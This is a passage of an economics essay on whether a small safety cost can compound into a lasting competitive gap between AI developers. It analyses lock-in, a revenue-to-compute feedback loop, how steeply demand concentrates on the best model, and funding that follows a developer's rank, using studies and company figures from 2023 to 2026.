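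These results support Arthur's claims that people follow earlier choices and that options of similar quality can end up in almost any order of popularity. They do not demonstrate lock-in, because participants could download several songs and gave up nothing by trying an unpopular one. Popularity probably influences a company choosing an AI model less than a teenager choosing a song, because the company can test several models on its own work. A small loss of quality from safety spending would then affect the company's choice more directly, and luck would matter less.

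### Which kinds of increasing returns apply to AI

Korinek and Vipra fear that the AI market will tip toward one or a few companies, as many markets for digital platforms did after the early 2000s. In those markets, many competitors followed the first mover in the hope of monopoly profits. The companies lost money for years until most of them gave up, and the survivors could then charge monopoly prices. Korinek and Vipra list four kinds of increasing returns that drove this process and add a fifth that is specific to AI.

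**Scale and scope.** Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little. The same model can also write code, check contracts and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the training cost over many uses. The number of developers that can survive depends on whether the market grows as fast as the cost of competing. If customers pay $60 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, the market can support six developers that each spend $10 billion a year on new models, but only two that each spend $30 billion. If the market can't support every developer, a small safety cost that would otherwise hardly matter could decide which one drops out first.

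**Network effects** are much weaker for AI models than for social networks, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. They could grow if models become platforms for other companies' products. Users and businesses built more than a hundred thousand custom versions of ChatGPT within a year of OpenAI launching the feature in November 2023.

**Data feedback.** Users generate data that can improve a model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra do not think user data is the main source of better models, and the benefit of extra data can shrink fast enough to favour a developer that is behind. Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, likewise expect the ten-millionth user to improve a model less than the first. They expect strong returns for general chatbots, moderate ones for models that serve a single industry, and small ones for personal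 assistants, because what an assistant learns about one user does little to help another.

**User inertia** is people's tendency to keep using a product they know, which makes it harder for a competitor to win them over. It comes closest to Arthur's assumption that buyers never switch, but how much it protects an AI developer depends on how difficult or expensive it is for customers to switch.

**Returns to a developer's own models.** A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next model faster. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could put the leader further and further ahead, provided that new improvements do not become harder to find too quickly. Unlike the other four, this feedback requires no customers. A developer that delays a release for more safety tests can still use the model for its own research, but one that trains a weaker model to save compute for safety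 gets less help with that research.

Korinek and Vipra describe forces that might tip the market in future. They found fierce competition in 2024, only a year after describing a market with one clear leader. The forces they list also include early access to scarce compute, data and talent. Researchers want to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer often has to pay extra to hire them. This advantage could make a lead last longer even if few customers are loyal.

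Lock-in can protect careful and careless developers alike. In the numerical example, suppose A wins despite its safety cost and another 100 buyers choose it. Even buyers with a taste for B would then get 20.1 more from A, so A's developer could add about a hundred times its original safety cost without losing any buyers. A careful early leader could therefore become much more careful after winning. Korinek and Vipra also accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to give up some competition for safety. But a careless winner would be equally protected from safer rivals, and the hope of winning first gives every developer a reason to postpone safety spending.

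## The loop from revenue to compute to better models

A developer with a slightly weaker model earns less, so it can buy less compute for its next model and may fall further behind. This is the most direct way for a small safety cost to compound. Whether the cost compounds depends on how much of the gap carries over from each round to the next.

### The loop gain

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 percent. The loop has three elasticities: revenue with respect to model quality, quality with respect to effective compute, and the compute budget with respect to revenue. Their product is the loop gain, L. If they are 3, 0.2 and 1, L is 0.6. A developer with 1 percent less compute then has a model that is 0.2 percent worse, earns 0.6 percent less, and can afford 0.6 percent less compute for its next model.

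Let x(n) be the gap between two developers at model generation n, measured as the natural logarithm of the rival's effective compute divided by the careful developer's. A gap of 0.02 means about 2 percent less compute, and a gap of 0.69 means half as much. The gap in the next generation is

x(n+1) = (1 − k)·L·x(n) + c

Here c is the safety cost that the careful developer bears in every generation, and k is the share of the gap that catch-up closes each time. In the table, the developers start out equal and c is 0.02. The lags are based on effective compute growing 26-fold a year, as before.

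| L | k | Gap after ten generations | Compute shortfall | Lag | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 4% | 4 days | Stays at 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 18% | 22 days | Grows by 0.02 each generation |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.52 | 40% | 58 days | Grows faster and faster |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 10% | 12 days | Levels off near 0.125 |

When L is 0.5, half of each gap carries over. The first safety payment contributes 0.02 to the gap, then 0.01, then 0.005, so feedback only doubles the cost of safety. When L is 1, the whole gap carries over and each new payment adds to it. When L is 1.2, the gap would grow even without new payments, and after twenty generations the careful developer would have about 2 percent of its rival's compute. Catch-up of 30 percent per generation is enough to prevent this, because 0.7 times 1.2 is 0.84. In general, the gap levels off if (1 − k)·L is below 1, where k is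 the catch-up rate, so catch-up must be more than a sixth per generation when L is 1.2 and more than half when L is 2.

The loop gain L also determines whether a developer can close the gap by dropping its safety work. If it stops that work after ten generations, the gap halves every generation when L is 0.5, stays at 0.20 when L is 1, and keeps growing when L is 1.2. In the last case, the developer would need about 11 percent more compute in every generation than its revenue would pay for just to hold the gap at 0.52.

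Ten rounds of this loop could take much longer than ten model releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months, according to Korinek and Vipra, but turning revenue into chips takes longer. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a lease that Anthropic announced in October 2026 for chips that will start to arrive in 2027. If each round takes a year, the 58-day lag would take ten years to build up. Short-term rentals are quicker, and Anthropic got about half of its third-quarter compute that way.

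### How much revenue depends on compute

L does not depend on the scale we use to measure quality, because quality appears in two of the elasticities and cancels out. If budgets follow revenue one for one, L reaches 1 when a 1 percent drop in effective compute reduces a developer's revenue by 1 percent. That drop in compute raises reducible loss by about 0.15 percent, so for L to reach 1, revenue would have to fall almost 7 percent for every 1 percent rise in reducible loss. The same drop shortens the time horizon by about 0.6 percent, so revenue would have to fall 1.7 percent for every 1 percent of horizon lost.

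Hao and Merrill model the link between quality and revenue. A model is useless to a customer if its quality is below that customer's minimum, and the price a developer can charge rises with the number of customers whose minimum its model meets. In the version where demand responds most strongly, both the price and the amount sold rise in proportion to quality, so revenue rises with the square of quality, an elasticity of 2. Multiplying this by 0.15, the elasticity of quality with respect to compute, gives an elasticity of revenue with respect to compute of 0.3. The version that best matches the industry's actual spending on training gives about 0.23 for a high-quality model, ignoring the cost of serving customers.

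Both figures are probably too low for a competitive market. Hao and Merrill assume a single seller, whose better model attracts only people who would otherwise have bought less or nothing. A developer with rivals can also win customers from them. The fitted figure also assumes that current training budgets are profitable. If developers are overspending, demand responds less than that figure implies.

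Actual sales give a similar number for the industry as a whole. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew a little more than fourfold in 2025. If effective compute grew 26-fold, each 1 percent of extra compute came with about 0.4 percent of extra revenue. But both companies were improving, and many customers were trying AI for the first time, so the figure doesn't measure how much one developer loses by being slightly worse than the other, which is the largest unknown in L.

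### How far budgets follow revenue

Developers spend a large share of their revenue on compute. The table's 2024 revenue figures for OpenAI are upper limits derived from You and Bye's growth rates. Epoch AI based its 2025 figures for Anthropic on projections that The Information reported late that year.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
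| OpenAI, 2024 | At most $6.5 billion | $5 billion on research | At least 77% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion on research, $2.7 billion on serving customers | 91% and 60% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion in total | 48% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $9.9 billion in total | 58% |

Spending a high share of revenue on research compute does not imply a high elasticity. The elasticity is 1 whether a developer always spends half its revenue on research compute or always spends a tenth. If investors provide a fixed sum regardless of sales, the elasticity can be close to zero. Anthropic was nearly in that position in 2025. It had $1.8 billion of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, but it spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Sales affected its research budget mainly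 by changing how much investors were willing to provide.

Revenue now matters more directly. Anthropic's operations produced $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. Between those periods, its compute spending rose 4.3-fold, to $18.8 billion, while its revenue rose about 13-fold. Taken at face value, this implies that the elasticity of compute spending with respect to revenue was 0.57. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, however, revenue rose 47 percent and compute spending 77 percent, which implies an elasticity of 1.5. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. OpenAI's revenue also tripled in the year to August, so its elasticity would be about 1.

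None of these measures what we need, because revenue and compute both rise when the whole industry grows. The third quarter is more informative. Anthropic's growth slowed, which Mowshowitz blames largely on weaker models, but the company increased its compute spending faster than before, so the slowdown evidently did not shrink the budget straight away.

Long contracts explain part of this. About 70 percent of Anthropic's $630 billion in infrastructure deals are non-cancellable (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Losing customers may even help research for a while by freeing chips for training, which Anthropic already schedules around peak hours to reduce costs (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

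*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $448 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion, owes $60 billion in fixed bills that contribute nothing to its next model, and spends the other $40 billion on research. A 1 percent fall in revenue then cuts research by 2.5 percent. Fixed bills can therefore push the elasticity well above 1 once a developer has used up its reserves.

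A careful developer's budget also shrinks when it cuts prices to keep customers, and it shrinks more than if the developer let them go. A developer that loses 1 percent of its customers saves the cost of serving them, but one that keeps them by cutting prices 1 percent saves nothing. At Anthropic's 2025 gross margin of 40 percent, that price cut reduces the money left for research and other costs by 2.5 percent.

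Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the world's capacity to serve AI models grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. If every developer pays the same price, scarcity does not narrow the gap between them, because 10 percent more money still buys 10 percent more compute. But a developer whose sales jump unexpectedly has to buy late and pay more. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices it describes as significantly higher than those in its long-term contracts. Part of that quarter's 77 percent rise in spending therefore came from higher prices rather than more compute.

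Comparing the two largest independent developers gives little support for a strong link between revenue and planned compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. Yet OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030 and planned 30 gigawatts of capacity, according to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, while Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in the previous eleven months. These figures compare OpenAI's plans with Anthropic's contracts, and Anthropic took the lead in revenue only recently, so its compute may still follow. For now, expectations and access to capital seem to matter at least as much as current sales. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, likewise thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute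 growth.

### When another business pays

The loop is weakest for developers that belong to larger companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.58 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, so we could learn almost nothing about whether model sales limit DeepMind's budget by dividing its research compute by Alphabet's revenue. Meta had about a million H100 equivalents, although it had given its Llama models away. If a parent pays 80 percent of a developer's compute budget whatever its models earn, and the rest is proportional to sales, the budget elasticity falls from 1 to 0.2, and an L of 1.2 falls to 0.24.

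A parent company may also have plenty of chips to redirect, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. But it can also decide that its chips are worth more to a rival. According to 龙, SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, rents servers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google sells Anthropic chips and cloud capacity. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. A parent company that profits from the leader's success has less reason to keep funding its own lagging developer.

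The same safety cost can therefore compound for one developer and not for another. A careful laboratory inside Google could trail its competitors for years if Alphabet were willing to keep funding it. An independent developer has to persuade customers or investors to pay for each new model.

### Sutton's endogenous sunk costs

A few developers could dominate the market even if the loop gain is small. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a few firms dominate some markets however large those markets grow. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. For a salt producer, this is roughly the cost of an efficient plant. Sutton called this cost exogenous because technology sets it, and a larger market has room for more producers. A soft-drinks company can also spend more on advertising to make customers willing to pay more.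 This sunk cost is endogenous because the company chooses how much to spend. As the market grows, winning customers becomes more valuable, so firms spend more to win them, and this absorbs the revenue that could have supported newcomers.

The number of firms follows from a short calculation. In a standard model where N identical firms compete, each earns S/N² before fixed costs, where S is total customer spending. Firms enter until this equals the fixed cost F, so N = √(S/F). If the market quadruples and F stays the same, the number of firms doubles. If F also quadruples, the number does not change. When firms choose F to improve quality, Sutton's model gives

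(N − 1)²/N = β/2

Here β is the percentage by which a firm must raise its fixed spending to increase what customers will pay by 1 percent. In the most responsive version of Hao and Merrill's model, what customers will pay rises by 0.15 percent for every 1 percent of extra compute. If that is right, β is 6.7 and the market can support about five developers. The equation no longer includes market size, so the number of developers is the same whether customers spend $100 billion or $10 trillion. Epoch AI's estimates also cover five developers, but the match is partly luck, because nobody has measured β.

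Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could support many small producers where firms advertised little, but even the largest markets stayed concentrated where firms advertised heavily.

AI fits the theory in some ways. Training is a large fixed cost that improves quality, and developers have spent more on it as the market has grown. The compute used to train frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*. The same article counts 14 companies that had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. This is limited evidence against Sutton, because his theory concerns the cost of matching the best model, and matching an old one gets cheaper every year. His theory also doesn't rule out newcomers that can afford to compete, such as xAI, which reached the top three of Korinek and Vipra's ranking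 within 17 months of its founding.

Sutton's account of escalation fits less well where quality depends on the compute used for each request. About 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on serving customers, and a model that reasons for longer before answering costs more every time someone uses it. A small developer can buy this kind of quality without a large customer base to spread the cost over. Escalation is also weaker when customers want different things, because a better coding model may not attract people who want a better writing assistant. And while the cost of a finished training run is sunk, the cost of unused chips is not, because their owner can rent them out, as SpaceX has done.

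Even if Sutton is right about AI, safety costs need not compound. Firms in his model base their spending on the profits they expect and are not limited by last year's revenue. The same five developers could dominate for decades while their ranking kept changing. But if competition has driven spending up until every developer only breaks even, a careful developer that bears a safety cost its rivals avoid will lose money on every generation of models, and someone will have to cover that loss each time.

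### Whether L is above 1

The elasticities above allow some rough estimates of the loop gain.

| Assumptions | Revenue lost per 1% less compute | Budget lost per 1% less revenue | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and Merrill's fitted demand | 0.23% | 1% | 0.23 |
| Revenue proportional to time horizon | 0.6% | 1% | 0.6 |
| The same, but the developer cuts prices at a 40% margin | 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.5 |
| Revenue proportional to time horizon, but a parent pays 80% of the budget | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.12 |

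These estimates assume that a 1 percent smaller budget means 1 percent less effective compute. The loss could be larger, because the budget also funds research. If algorithmic efficiency falls in the same proportion, a budget that stays 1 percent smaller eventually reduces effective compute by about 2 percent, and every value of L doubles. But algorithms are easier to copy than chips, so catch-up would probably cancel part of the extra loss. Followers should in theory also need fewer experiments, but Epoch AI examined two Chinese developers and found that MiniMax's spending fitted this theory while Z.ai's did not.

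L therefore plausibly lies between about 0.1 and 3, a range that runs from a negligible effect to rapid divergence. For the loop through revenue alone, L is probably below 1 at present, because investors and parent companies still pay for so much compute. That guess depends on how readily customers leave a slightly worse model. It would also be less reliable if outside funding ran out and developers had to rely on sales.

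An accident could provide better evidence. Suppose a data centre is delayed for reasons unrelated to demand, and one developer loses 10 percent of the compute for training a model. If the next model, paid for with revenue from that weaker one, has a compute shortfall of more than 10 percent, then (1 − k)·L is above 1, and so is L. A smaller shortfall could mean that L is low or that catch-up is offsetting a high L, so researchers would have to measure catch-up separately.

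Ordinary ups and downs are much less informative. If 84 percent of each gap really carried over to the next generation, as in the example with catch-up, researchers comparing two developers would need about 45 generations of data to rule out full carryover with 95 percent confidence. Better reporting by developers would help sooner. Anthropic has proposed compute allocation as one of three measurements for tracking AI development inside frontier developers. If several developers published their research compute every quarter, outsiders could at least see whose research compute falls after a weak model.

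## Whether demand concentrates on the best model

The largest unknown in the loop gain is how much revenue a developer loses when its model is slightly worse than a rival's. Under winner-take-most demand, a slightly better product earns a far larger share of revenue, so a safety cost too small for most customers to notice could lose a developer most of its sales. If customers want different things, or care more about price, the same safety cost loses the developer only a few customers.

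### Rosen's superstars

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) gives two reasons why a few performers earn enormous sums while others who are almost as good earn little. First, a performer can serve a larger audience with little extra effort, because recording an album takes the same work for ten thousand listeners as for ten million. Second, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Several mediocre concerts do not add up to one outstanding one, and most patients would pay well over 10 percent extra for a surgeon who saves 10 percent more lives.

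Economists still disagree about both parts of this account. In *Substitution and superstars*, Perri (2014) points out that Rosen's model does not need the second condition, because better performers earn disproportionately more simply by selling more. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) disputes that stars owe their success to greater talent. If Adler is right, stars are more like the hit songs in Salganik's experiment.

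AI models only partly meet the first condition. A developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing but needs chips to answer each request. If the leading developer runs short of chips, some customers have to wait, pay more or use the second-best model. Fradkin (2025) suggests in *Demand for LLMs* that such limits may stop any one developer from capturing the market.

### How steep demand has to be

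Economists often describe choices between competing products with a logit model. Each buyer picks the product he values most. His valuation has two parts: quality, on which all buyers agree, and a personal preference that varies at random from buyer to buyer. If two AI models cost the same and one is better by Δq percent, then

share of the better model / share of the worse model = exp(β × Δq)

Here β is the weight buyers give to quality relative to their personal preferences. In the table, two developers would split the market equally if their models were equally good.

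| β | Worse model's share at a 1% gap | Revenue it loses at a 1% gap | Worse model's share at a 10% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 49.3% | 1.5% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 91% | Almost nothing |

A 1 percent gap decides the market only in the last row, but safety costs can compound even when demand is much less sensitive to quality. If we measure quality by time horizon and budgets are proportional to revenue, the loop gain reaches 1 when a 1 percent shorter horizon reduces revenue by 1.7 percent. With two equal developers, this requires a β of only 0.033, at which a 1 percent gap splits the market 49.2 to 50.8. With five equal developers, a β of 0.021 is enough, because each has more rivals to lose customers to. Evidence that no model dominates the market therefore does not show whether safety costs compound.

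### What business buyers choose

The most detailed evidence comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. It handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. They also used records of which models individual firms used on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. Neither source covers people who use ChatGPT or other chatbots directly, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent OpenRouter use. In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that uses only the OpenRouter data and reports the same patterns in prices, turnover and demand.

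Buyers move to new models quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of its tokens, and none of the ten existed in February. But buyers sometimes move to a newer model from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. A cheap, fast model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new use without taking it from other models. These comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of a launch, so they could miss customers who leave slowly.

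Different models also lead in different uses. Demirer and colleagues divided requests into twelve categories, and Google's models led in just over half of them. Anthropic's models led in programming until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which some coding apps offered for free.

Most buyers do not use the best model. On an index that combines eight benchmarks, the top model in December 2025 scored above 70. The median token came from a model that scored 44, and 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less. Among types of use, programming had the highest average model score, at 51, followed by science at 47, trivia at 37 and translation at 32.

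Translation was nevertheless the most concentrated category. Economists measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the results, so two equal sellers give 5,000 and a monopoly gives 10,000. Translation scored close to 8,000, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 for programming. A model can therefore win most of a market by being cheap and good enough, and a careful developer would lose that market because its prices would be higher.

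Individual firms also concentrate their use on one model. In any month, more than half of the firms on Azure used a single model, and most of the rest put over 90 percent of their use on one. Even when each firm relies almost entirely on one model, a developer's total sales can change gradually with the quality of its models if firms differ in which model they prefer. We cannot infer loyalty to a company from these figures, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time. Some other buyers use a wider mix of models. Fradkin found that two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, each used several developers' models, and the *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads on Vercel's own marketplace use more than 30 models on average.

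Demirer and colleagues' prices give a rough estimate of how much revenue a small lag costs. Across the models on OpenRouter, prices were 3.9 percent higher for each extra index point. The best available score rose from 24 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to just over 70 in December 2025, or about 1.4 points a month. A developer that loses 10 percent of its compute and falls 12 days behind would therefore trail by about half a point and could charge about 2 percent less. If it sold as much as before, each 1 percent of lost compute would cost it 0.2 percent of its revenue, close to the 0.23 percent from Hao and Merrill's model. But the index alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices, and the comparison covers models of very different kinds, so the same relationship may not hold between two leaders half a point apart.

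### Why buyers pass over cheaper open models

Some developers publish their models' internal numbers, or weights, so that any company can run the models and charge for access. Demirer and colleagues estimate that these open-weight models cost almost 90 percent less than closed models with the same index score. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens still only rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, and it was back at 25 percent by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share consistently below 30 percent, which contradicts its own chart.)

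Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, treat the dominance of closed models as a puzzle. In their OpenRouter data, closed models had an advantage of about 10 percent on the main benchmarks, and open models typically caught up within three to six months. Yet closed models accounted for 80 percent of tokens and more than 95 percent of revenue. Many buyers paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and did better on the benchmarks. In a simulation, moving all of those buyers to the better open model cut the average price by more than 70 percent. Across the whole market, this would have saved customers about $24.8 billion in 2025.

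They suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand, poor information or reluctance to use foreign models might explain the choice, but they cannot tell which. The reason matters to a careful developer. If buyers stay out of habit, a slightly worse model loses few of them. If closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss, such as making fewer mistakes on long tasks, buyers may be very sensitive to quality. Fradkin's data from early 2025 don't settle the question either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 percent on a coding benchmark and cost $3 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73 percent and cost $1.25, yet buyers used Claude more.

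More recent data count against habit as the main explanation, at least for expensive models. On Vercel's marketplace, AI Gateway, users can change models with one line of code. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that three in five large users changed at least a quarter of their mix of models in July 2026, yet Anthropic still received 65 percent of the spending. When Anthropic's most capable model, Claude Fable 5, became available again that month after a three-week suspension under export controls, daily use returned to almost exactly its earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it, so they had evidently chosen it for its capabilities and not out of habit.

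### Tokens and money

A developer's share of spending matters more to the feedback loop than its share of tokens, and the two can differ widely. Codesota's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* estimates that 30 leading apps on OpenRouter spent $74.6 million in a month, including $25.1 million on Claude Opus 4.6. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) ranks the same model about fourth by tokens.

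| Data | Seller or model | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter, 2025 | All closed models | 80% | Over 95% |
| Codesota, OpenRouter apps, spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 34% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic | 30% | 65% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Open-weight models | 36% | 9% |

The premium is largest in programming. Anthropic received more than 80 percent of what Vercel's customers spent on coding agents, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens. Vercel's data cover only its own customers, and it calculates their spending from list prices, so discounts would change the spending shares.

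Even buyers who pay Anthropic's prices seldom choose its best model. The investor Tunguz cites data from the payments company Ramp in which Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of Anthropic's tokens and 11 percent of spending on Anthropic a month after launch. Ramp's customers are also turning to cheaper models. Roytburg reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) that frontier models' share of their use fell from 53 percent in early August 2026 to 45 percent by September. Some companies now set a mid-tier model as the default for their staff.

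Vercel's explanation is that buyers first decide how good a model a task needs, as customers do in Hao and Merrill's model, and then choose on price among the models that qualify. Price competition is stronger among cheaper models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices for economy models halve every 1.1 years, compared with 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

These premiums show that programmers will pay several times more for a model much better than DeepSeek's cheapest, but they don't measure β. A careful developer needs to know how many programmers would leave for a rival that is 1 percent better. Its models' closest rivals are probably other closed models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, estimates that when a product's price changes, buyers switch about 15 times as strongly within its group, open or closed, as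 between the two groups. Price clearly still matters between the two largest closed developers. By September, Ramp's customers were paying OpenAI 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents, and OpenAI's share of tokens was growing.

### When AI does whole jobs

A company that asks AI for suggestions can discard the bad ones, but if it hands over a whole job, it suffers the full consequences of any mistake it fails to notice. A small gap in reliability could then decide which model it buys, as with the choice of surgeon in Rosen's example.

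Suppose a careful developer and its rival each charge $50 for a job that a person would do for $1,000. The rival's model fails on 10 percent of jobs. The careful developer has 10 percent less compute, so its model has a time horizon about 6 percent shorter. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every stage of the job, the careful developer's model will fail on 10.6 percent of jobs. To make up for the extra failures, the careful developer has to charge $3 less per job if each failure costs the buyer $500, or $30 less if each failure costs $5,000.

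At a gross margin of 40 percent, the careful developer normally keeps $20 from each job after the cost of serving the customer. A $3 discount cuts this by 15 percent, and if its research budget shrinks in proportion, the loop gain is about 1.5. With a $30 discount the developer would lose money on every job, so the rival gets all the business, although either model is still far cheaper than paying a person. The careful developer can no longer match its rival profitably once a failure costs more than about $3,300, or 67 times the fee.

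The result changes if the buyer can detect failures cheaply. Suppose an automatic test catches every failed job and the model tries again. The careful developer's model needs only 0.7 percent more attempts on average. If the developer pays for those extra attempts, its gross profit falls by about 1 percent, and the loop gain is about 0.1. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which won't be true of jobs that are too hard for the model.

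Buyers would also have trouble telling which model is more reliable. A buyer would need to run about 40,000 jobs on each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10 and 10.6 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few companies could do so before one of the developers released a new model. Most would have to rely on public benchmarks, reputation or a short trial, and a short trial would often favour the less reliable model by chance.

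One set of legal tests suggests how far some work is from this situation. Tunguz reports in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* that the legal software company Harvey gave two models 100 tasks. An open-weight model that Harvey had trained further fully completed 15 of them at a cost of $84, and Anthropic's Opus completed 14 at a cost of $954. A difference of one task could easily be chance, and a buyer who has to check and repair 85 percent of the work has good reason to choose the cheaper model.

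Companies also show little sign of having handed whole jobs to AI on a large scale. If AI agents were working around the clock without supervision, their use should be spread more evenly over the week than other business spending. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that businesses' use of AI tokens falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. People therefore still seem to start most of the work, and they can catch some of the mistakes. This could change soon. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work, according to Roytburg. Under such a contract, the developer would bear part of the cost of failure, but the customer would still bear the cost of mistakes that nobody noticed when the work was delivered.

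### Where demand is steep

Demand probably concentrates most on the best model for long programming tasks and for other work in which a hidden mistake costs far more than the AI does. It concentrates only a little for translation, trivia and routine business tasks that many models can do, and for work that software can check.

Intelligence matters less to users in everyday conversation than in programming. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used blind comparisons of chatbots' answers to estimate how much users gained from better chatbots between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater intelligence accounted for 71 percent of the gain in coding. In practical guidance, 44 to 47 percent of the gain came from tone, readability and formatting. Users also strongly disliked tentative answers. A careful developer may therefore lose few everyday users by spending compute on safety,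 but it could lose many by making its chatbot hedge more.

The parts of the market where model quality matters less offer limited protection, because they bring in little money. Open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens processed through Vercel but less than a tenth of its customers' spending. A careful developer that falls back on cheap, routine work could keep many users and still be unable to pay for its next frontier model. One that relies on programming has the revenue, but its customers are probably the quickest to notice if its model gets worse.

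## Funding that follows a developer's rank

Customers pay for what a model can do today, while investors pay for what they expect its developer to earn years from now. Those expectations can be partly self-fulfilling, because investors' money affects what the developer can build.

The financier George Soros calls this reflexivity, meaning that investors' beliefs change the facts they are about. In *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle* (2014), he gives the example of a property boom. Cheap credit raises property prices, so fewer borrowers default. Lenders then conclude that lending is safe and relax their standards, which raises prices again. They mistakenly think that the value of property does not depend on their own lending. Eventually prices fall and the process runs in reverse, usually faster.

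Soros notes that a company can also raise its earnings per share for a while by selling shares at an inflated price. Suppose a company has 100 shares and earns $100 a year, or $1 a share. It sells 10 new shares and invests the money at a 10 percent return. If the new shares sell for $10 each, the company still earns $1 a share. If enthusiasm has pushed the price to $50, it earns $1.36 a share, and the higher earnings seem to justify some of the enthusiasm.

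For an AI developer, the loop starts when investors see a strong model and conclude that its developer is ahead. They value the company more highly, which lowers its cost of capital (the share of the company it must give up for each dollar it raises). The developer spends the money on chips and researchers, which improve its next model. A safety cost can weaken the loop by making the current model look slightly worse.

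A lower valuation need not mean a smaller budget. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026). The new investors therefore got 6.7 percent of the company. If they had thought the existing business was worth 2 percent less, Anthropic could have raised the same sum by selling 6.9 percent. Its shareholders would have been slightly poorer, but it could have bought just as many chips. Founders sometimes refuse to sell more shares because they fear losing control. Anthropic's founders have less to fear, because a special share gives them 50.1 percent of most shareholder votes, however many ordinary shares the company issues, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

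Outside capital is also less steady than revenue. Anthropic raised $65 billion at once, more than its annualised revenue of $47 billion at the time. Investors may also overreact to small changes in sales. If revenue grows 1 percent less than expected this year, and investors expect the same shortfall in each of the next three years, they will lower their forecast for the final year by about 4 percent. In the loop gain, the elasticity of the budget with respect to revenue could therefore be anything from zero, if the developer sells more shares to raise the same amount, to about 4, if it sells a fixed fraction of the company and investors extrapolate.

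### Experiments with early success

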